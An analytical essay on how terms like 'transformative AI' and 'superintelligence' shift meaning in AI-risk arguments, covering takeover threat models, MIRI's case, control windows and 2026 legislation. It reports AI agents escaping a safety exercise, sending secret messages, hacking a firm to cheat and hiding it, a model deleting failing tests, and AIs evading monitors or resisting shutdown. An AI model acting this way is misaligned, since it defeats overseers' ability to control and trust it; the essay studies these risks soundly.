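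In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of a version that takes place over years, "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. He compared this to a car's "check engine" light because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning. He also did not accept "AI is a big deal" as evidence for any particular danger. He thought the risks of war between great powers, bad decisions that become permanent and accidents with advanced systems each needed separate evidence, and that the evidence for each was thin.

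Some critics of AI risk arguments complain that they can't find a fixed argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to people who say that their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with these people, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". This is frustrating, but it isn't evidence of bad faith. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe while rejecting the rest. Two researchers who hold different arguments aren't switching between claims. The objection applies only if someone uses the evidence for one argument to support the conclusion of another.

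The terms in the conclusion can also have a weak and a strong meaning. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* points out that most people take "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while specialists use a different and more controversial definition. Someone could argue that people might permanently lose influence while remaining prosperous, and call this an existential catastrophe. Many readers would then think the argument was about extinction.

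A more hostile criticism concerns motives. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* says that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. That might explain why a vague term survives, but it doesn't show that any particular argument using the term is wrong.

### The error in numbers

Suppose that over some period there is a 50% chance of transformative AI and a 20% chance of superintelligence, which would also count as transformative. If superintelligence arrives, there is a 50% chance that it takes over. Suppose also that AI can take over only if it is superintelligent. Then:

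chance of takeover = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

chance of takeover, given transformative AI = 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20

The mistake is to remember that "advanced AI" has a 50% chance of taking over and apply that figure to transformative AI. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is two and a half times the correct figure. It is too high because in 30% of all cases AI is transformative but not superintelligent, and the example assumed that those cases carry no risk of takeover.

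A writer may reject that assumption. If q is the chance of takeover in the milder cases, the total becomes:

chance of takeover = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × q

| Chance of takeover without superintelligence (q) | Chance of takeover overall | Chance of takeover, given transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 23% |
| 20% | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

Karnofsky tries to show that q is well above zero by arguing that human-level AIs could win by numbers. Someone who takes the 50% figure for granted has assumed the bottom row without arguing for it.

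Another defence is that transformative AI would soon build superintelligence through the research feedback loop. The 50% figure would then be roughly right, but the 20% figure would be wrong. If nine in ten cases of transformative AI led to superintelligence within the period, the chance of superintelligence would be 45% and the chance of takeover would be 22.5%. A writer can't call superintelligence unlikely in order to sound cautious and also assume that transformative AI would lead to it.

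Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that transformative AI is harmless or unimportant because a takeover by superintelligence is unlikely. Clarke sometimes hears people cite wide disagreement about risk scenarios as a reason to reject the whole case for working on AI, though that disagreement counts only against the arguments that rely on a particular scenario.

### Testing the charge on three texts

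Karnofsky opens his 2016 post by saying that Open Philanthropy plans to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. He then defines transformative AI, but he does not use the definition to argue for a strong conclusion about its dangers, though a hurried reader could assume he does. He says that the post does not discuss the risks, and he warns that they may differ from those of superintelligence.

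His use of the survey by Müller and Bostrom is also sound, because he took a forecast for a harder milestone as support for an easier one, which is the reverse of a motte-and-bailey.

Cotra's 2022 essay does connect transformative AI with takeover, but it argues for each step and lists the assumptions it needs, so readers can judge whether those assumptions are true.

A definition from the research organisation Convergence Analysis is more open to this objection. The organisation explains why it plans for risk scenarios around transformative AI, which it defines as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The definition draws on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who wrote of AI with the *potential* to lead to *practically* irreversible change, but it omits both qualifications. A reader could now move from a change like electrification, which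 people would not want to reverse, to a loss of control that they could not reverse.

The same post gives a much milder account of how AI could transform society. It suggests that automating a large fraction of current tasks could do so, and that a system better than at least half of skilled adults might plausibly be enough. Yet it says that if transformative AI is two years away, "we may need immediate and drastic global action to prevent calamity". Under Shackel's substitution, the warning is that we may need such action if AI that automates a large fraction of current tasks is two years away. That may be true, but when the claim is put this way, it clearly needs a supporting argument.

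In the post, Convergence Analysis partly guards against this reading by writing "may", by asking what a powerful AI agent would want and whether it could improve itself, and by promising a later article on whether transformative AI would act on its own goals. It therefore knew that the danger depended on further questions, and the fault lies mostly in a definition that already sounds like the conclusion. The post could have avoided the problem by saying "changes that people could reverse only with great difficulty".

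### Forecasts that slip between milestones

A date forecast for a weak claim can be applied to a strong one as easily as a probability can. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast".

In her own 2026 forecasts, for example, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. If "a couple" means two, the dates are two, four and five years away. A journalist could describe any of these milestones as "AI that does AI research by itself", and the choice would change the forecast by up to a factor of 2.5.

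Earlier in the year she had forecast the "full automation of AI R&D", meaning the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. She calls that threshold "pretty arbitrary" and places it somewhat beyond parity. A reader who applied the date for adequacy to full automation would expect full automation years too early.

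The slip is more serious when the later milestone is the dangerous one. Cotra thinks AIs could easily take over the world, if they wanted to, once they reached supremacy in AI *production*. Someone could combine this with her forecast for research adequacy and wrongly report that she has forecast that AI will be capable of an easy takeover in two years.

Forecasts from different people are even harder to compare. In their 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not to exist within ten years, or by about 2036, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

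One person could consistently believe that AI will excel at research by 2027 and run chip factories and power plants without people by 2036, even though someone could quote both dates as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same milestone, so their estimates do conflict.

Similar confusion surrounds claims that a milestone has already passed. According to Planned Obsolescence, Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified as AGI, and that it at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed. If Ball was right about the definition, a worried reader might conclude from old warnings about AGI that catastrophe is imminent, while a sceptic might point out that AGI has come and nothing terrible has happened. Both would be applying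 predictions about a more demanding milestone to a system that had met only a weaker one.

More specific forecasts reduce the problem but don't remove it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that the result was more ambiguous when she came to score it. A forecast about "transformation" will be much harder to settle than one about journal papers.

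### Müller and Cannon's charge against the older argument

Replacing superintelligence with another milestone isn't what created the problem of shifting meanings. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found something similar in the classical argument. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduced it to two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
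2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises of the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The first premise is about general intelligence, which at least matches people's abilities in every relevant respect, including the ability to reason about ethics. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. An AI with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, and might give them up. If the word has two meanings, the premises don't together support the conclusion.

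Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who accept the classical argument expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the AI could have this thought without acting on it. It might correctly conclude that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and still care only about Go. It could also consider replacing its goal with a better one, but it would have to judge "better" by the only standard it has, the number of games it wins.

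An AI of this kind would change its goal only in unusual situations. Häggström imagines one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find if the paperclip maker refuses, but will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

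Häggström concludes that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. This answers the charge of ambiguity well, because the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, such as planning and persuasion, are all ways of achieving a goal. The first premise is still stronger than the argument requires. When a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that superintelligence *could* escape control, one of the two philosophers accepted that the stronger wording might be unnecessary.

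Häggström accepts that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to obey them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that his reply is slightly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. If there were a 20% chance that they all hold, and this would make AI completely safe, a risk of 10% would only fall to 8%. AI might also be unsafe even if they do hold, because the true morality could favour replacing humans with beings that feel more pleasure.

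Müller and Cannon's charge concerns a word that changes meaning inside one argument, whereas a motte-and-bailey can involve different claims made on different occasions. The case for risk from transformative AI can have both problems. Written out in the same form, a careless version says:

1. Transformative AI is likely within a few decades.
2. Transformative AI could permanently disempower humanity.

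The first premise is easiest to defend if "transformative" refers to automating many jobs, but the second is easiest to defend if it refers to AI that can deceive governments and defeat armies. Häggström's solution was to find one meaning that works throughout, and a defender of this argument has to do the same. Carlsmith comes closest, by leaving out the word "transformative" and applying the same conditions, on ability, planning and awareness of power, at every step. Other words can still shift in meaning. Grace worries, for example, that the kind of goal-directed behaviour that makes AI commercially useful may be weaker than the kind a takeover would require.

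### What a writer has to state

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument that states its disputed step as a separate premise. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Many people will reject the second premise, but nobody could take evidence for the first as evidence for both.

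To be free of the charge, a writer who starts from transformative AI has to do four things:

- Define the milestone in words that could replace the term in every sentence, including the conclusion.
- Give a reason for each step from the milestone to takeover or permanent loss of control.
- Say how much of the danger depends on superintelligence.
- Attach every date and probability to the milestone it was meant for.

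This can take only a few sentences. A writer might say: "I see a 50% chance of AI that can do nearly all scientific research by 2040. If it arrives, I see a 40% chance that it leads to superintelligence by then, and a 50% chance that superintelligence takes over. If it doesn't lead to superintelligence, I put the chance of takeover at 5%." The total chance of takeover is 11.5%, and ten points of that depend on superintelligence. A reader who accepts the writer's views on automation but sees only a 10% chance that it leads to superintelligence can recalculate the total as a little under 5%.

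## Why superintelligence returned to the debate, 2023–2026

Arguments based on transformative AI can leave out the word "superintelligence", at least until their last steps. But the word came back into use from 2023, among groups that don't all mean the same thing by it. AI companies used it for what they hoped to build, politicians used it for what they wanted to ban, and some of the people most worried about AI insisted that no weaker word would describe the danger.

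### What companies hope to build

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to steer AI much smarter than people. It chose the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 essay about the danger of extinction, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no way of controlling such a system or "preventing it from going rogue". OpenAI's methods relied on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, following a wave of resignations.

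Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it to superintelligence. That June, he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company.

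In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. The phrase makes superintelligence sound like something a person could own. OpenAI had used the word two years earlier for something that nobody knew how to supervise, so Zuckerberg either expected to solve that problem or had a weaker system in mind.

### What politicians want to ban

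In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of new technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They used the term for AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The following March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted their demand in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

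Campaigning for a ban on transformative AI would be hard because the term covers too many things people want, such as an AI that discovers a cure for ageing.

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they justified with incidents involving existing AI. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had got onto the internet in July, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they escaped during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. These agents were dangerous even though they were not superintelligent in Bostrom's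 sense.

In a summary published with the announcement, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions, either of which would be enough:

- AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

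Most writers use "AGI" for AI that only matches people, and an AI remote worker of ordinary human ability would qualify. The other definition doesn't mention intelligence. Like impact-defined milestones, it classifies a system by what it could do to the world, but it uses the effect that matters to people who fear a takeover.

The sponsors dropped the word "match" from the bill before unveiling it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill now covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

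The bill also bans AI with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds an AI's abilities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions.

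Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems, because its sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack computers. If that is right, the bill would most immediately affect AI much weaker than the superintelligence in its title. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, noted that the bill also went further than Sanders' social media post promoting it, which defended only a pause. Marcus called the pause a "defensible subset" of the proposal. He could accept a temporary pause and thought an AI agency was certainly necessary, but he opposed a permanent ban.

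Other proposals target the research feedback loop directly. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which a federal centre would track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. Evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including how much work AI completes without human review. In November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he later said that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win Republican votes.

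President Trump uses "superintelligence" far more broadly. In September 2026 he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November that the order didn't change the legal definition of AI, so the official term also covers spam filters.

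Trump also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". People who use the word in its older sense believe nearly the opposite.

### Why MIRI insists on superintelligence

MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, kept using the word "superintelligence" while others looked for alternatives. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion. *The Problem*, which MIRI's staff wrote independently of the book, reaches the same conclusion in a few thousand words.

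MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". It then argues in five steps:

1. **AI won't stop at human level.** Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Developers can often make an AI more capable by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal helped to limit the size of human brains.
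2. **It will pursue goals persistently.** Long projects keep running into obstacles, so an AI that finishes them must be good at getting round obstacles. Anyone who tries to change its goals or switch it off is also an obstacle.
3. **The goals will be wrong.** Developers grow AI through training and don't design its motives. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but what it produced was people who like sugar, including in junk food that harms them.
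4. **It will win.** MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking.
5. **There will be no second try.** The first real test of whether such a system is safe comes when it is already able to kill everyone.

MIRI accepts that experiments would slow the scientists down. But it expects the scientists to work less like software developers who test several designs a day and more like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because every launch is expensive. It also expects them to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can multiply and run tests much faster than anything human-sized.

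MIRI doesn't expect trade to protect people either, because an AI could stop trading once it would gain more by taking what people have, as humans stopped trading with horses after inventing the car.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. That confidence depends on how far AI outmatches humanity. An AI that was stronger than any one company but weaker than humanity combined might lose a conflict with humanity, and people could then learn from what it had done. Humanity would be nearly certain to lose only to an AI that outmatched everyone together, and people could not then correct a mistake in the AI's goals.

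People who accept this reasoning object to weaker milestones, such as transformative AI, for two reasons. First, these milestones can make the danger look smaller because they group systems that people could survive with ones they couldn't. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 15% chance of causing extinction might think every such system is moderately risky, or that most are harmless and a few would almost certainly kill everyone, and these beliefs call for different laws. Second, weaker milestones make it unclear what a law should forbid, since a country could automate half its offices without building the superintelligence MIRI fears.

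The mismatch also explains why MIRI thinks no one can win a race to superintelligence, which it compares to a suicide bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else. A government that built merely transformative AI might well gain an advantage over its rivals, so describing the danger as transformative AI gives it a reason to hurry. MIRI wants an international ban, starting with an "off switch", which means that governments know where the relevant chips are, confine advanced AI work to monitored sites and have a plan for shutting it down.

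### If near-human AI comes years earlier

MIRI's *The Problem* exaggerates in saying that AI vastly outperforms people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. When a reader objected, a defender of the essay conceded that this was hyperbole. The defender estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and that Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to beating everyone.

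The length of this period matters a great deal to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Suppose AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and every other remote job exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. He thinks this would change the situation in several ways:

- It would be much more obvious to everyone that AI is a huge deal.
- Researchers could study misalignment in real systems and see which remedies work.
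- They could use the AIs to do alignment research and to guard against more capable systems.
- The AIs might be misaligned themselves, but people could probably control them.

Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, but he thinks it is about a third as likely if people have a three-year window of this kind.

Some made-up figures show how much could depend on this. Suppose the chance of takeover is 90% without a window and 30% with one, and let w be the chance that people get the window:

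chance of takeover = 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w

Two people could agree about everything else, including how dangerous a superintelligence would be, and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Someone who is 90% sure of the window would put the risk at 36%, while someone who gives the window a 10% chance would put the risk at 84%.

One contributor to the essay doubted that a window would help so much. The contributor argued that hopeful researchers are too confident about what the window will look like, that the ways it might save humanity would probably fail together, and that a short introduction has no room for every special case. Shlegeris replied that MIRI should at least mention the window, even if it thinks the outcome is the same, just as someone who expects an invasion but doesn't know which coast it will reach shouldn't tell people that the enemy will land in the east.

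Yudkowsky denies that gradual progress removes the problem of having only one try. He imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The keepers may have ten years to study it instead of a day, but at some point they have to manage a dragon that can kill them using what they learned when it couldn't. The city faces the same problem if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

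Shlegeris agrees that nobody can avoid the leap entirely but doesn't think this shows that it will fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He argues that if AIs start plotting against people long before they could win, developers can catch them and experiment with remedies. If they could win long before they start plotting, developers have very capable AIs that can help. The danger is greatest if both happen at about the same time, and he sees no strong reason to expect that.

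OpenAI's runaway agents are some evidence that AIs will misbehave before they are able to defeat humanity. The agents hid their cheating from their supervisors, although they were nowhere near that capable. People discovered the cheating, which supports Shlegeris, but it took OpenAI nearly two weeks to find out.

People may still draw the wrong lessons from such incidents if an AI, like Cotra's Alex, can wait for a real opportunity. Another participant compared testing such an AI to testing a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one after launch. The participant also doubted that developers could fool a superintelligence with a staged opportunity.

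Yudkowsky also put rough numbers on the leap. He supposes that two dozen things change when AIs become strong enough to win. Researchers see early signs of twelve and find another six by looking, which leaves six surprises. He concludes that everyone dies if those surprises make a third of the researchers' solutions fail.

A reader objected that this depends on whether people need every solution to work. Take three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of surviving:

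| How the safeguards are related | Chance that people stay safe |
|---|---|
| All three must work, and they fail independently | 30% |
| Any one is enough, and they fail independently | 96% |
| Any one is enough, but whatever defeats one defeats them all | 67% |

Three monitoring systems that can each trigger a shutdown might belong in the middle row. If the AI found a way to disguise its thoughts from all three, they would be no better than one and would belong in the bottom row. Yudkowsky expects surprises of that kind.

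His other argument is that companies wouldn't wait until they had found and tested a remedy for every problem. In 2025 he pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code failed, and that nobody had stopped AI development over it. Shlegeris answered that many researchers, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this sort of cheating years earlier, so it was a poor example of a surprise. But he agreed that AI companies would probably be much more reckless than his own argument assumed.

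The reply is therefore stronger against MIRI's near certainty than against its view that superintelligence would be very dangerous. Its strength also depends on how fast AI research goes. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a three-year window shrinks to 18 months.

### A word that keeps weakening

Even people who share MIRI's fears have begun to doubt that the word "superintelligence" conveys them. Some people now use it for AI that is somewhat better than humans at coding, and they may well be able to build that without killing anyone. One suggestion is to call the dangerous kind "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that far outmatches humanity as a whole. The phrase is deliberately clumsy because people are less likely to borrow a term they don't enjoy saying.

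Critics of the phrase pointed out that an AI need not be overwhelmingly intelligent to overpower people, because its chances also depend on how well people defend themselves. A fairly modest system could win if people used only a fraction of their power against it. Conquerors have taken over large parts of the world with only limited advantages in intelligence. For this reason, one critic preferred the term "takeover-capable AI", which also defines the milestone by the AI's impact.

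The critics also wanted to distinguish AI that nobody can control from AI that could build an uncontrollable successor. People can still deal with the second kind by denying it the computing power it needs, and using one word for both would make that option easier to miss.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that something similar had already ruined the term "AGI". She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the differences between them didn't matter, and the term usefully pointed towards AI much more general than a spam filter. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so the differences matter. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

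Toner considers superintelligence just as fuzzy, but still distant enough as a concept for the term to be useful, though she adds that nobody knows how far away it is in time. When people predict a drastic change, she would prefer that they name its cause, such as fully automated AI research or self-sufficient AI. One of her readers thought "superintelligence" was already losing its clear meaning, like "AGI" before it, as people with something to gain changed its definition.

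The definitions in use support that reader:

| Who uses the word | What it covers | Would an AI worker of ordinary human ability count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | No |
| MIRI, 2025 | AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
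| Sanders and Casar, first summary, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Yes |
| Their bill as unveiled, 2026 | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not, though the ban on precursor traits might cover it |
| White House order, 2026 | All AI | Yes |

A campaigner who asks people to support a ban on superintelligence can no longer assume that they all mean the same thing by the word. Toner had made the same complaint about the term "AGI".

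### What brought the word back

Better arguments explain only part of the return. MIRI's case repeats most of Bostrom's premises, and the question of whether people get a second try goes back to his book. MIRI mainly adds evidence from modern AI. For example, it cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret when researchers tested it. This strengthens the premise about concealment but doesn't show that AI will outmatch humanity. The debate with Shlegeris made the disagreement more precise, but only in 2025, two years after OpenAI revived the word "superintelligence".

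Progress in AI fits the timing better. Once companies thought AGI was within reach, they needed a word for what came next, and Altman used "superintelligence" for this. But the word returned while models were far weaker than they are now, so people's expectations changed first. AI that does research and proves famous conjectures makes those expectations more reasonable, though it still falls short of MIRI's definition of superintelligence.

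Companies also have commercial reasons to use the word "superintelligence". A more ambitious goal can attract investors and staff, and "personal superintelligence" is plainly a marketing phrase. OpenAI's 2023 announcement is harder to read as advertising, since few firms promote a product by admitting that they can't control it. But MIRI suspects that the industry's work on alignment has often served as a "fig leaf to ward off regulation", and the admission could have helped OpenAI do that. It isn't clear from public statements which motive mattered more.

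Politics best explains the most recent uses of the word. Trump chose it for how it sounds. The sponsors of the ban needed to distinguish AI that people want from AI that they fear, and they were also responding to the companies' announcements that they meant to build superintelligence. If Altman and Zuckerberg had kept talking about AGI, Sanders might have tried to ban that instead, and his first definition comes close to covering AGI.

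The companies' motives would be easier to judge if a ban looked likely to pass. Sanders and Casar's bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so a company can still call its product superintelligent without penalty. If doing so could lead to 20 years in prison, a company that had used the word only for publicity would have a strong reason to stop.
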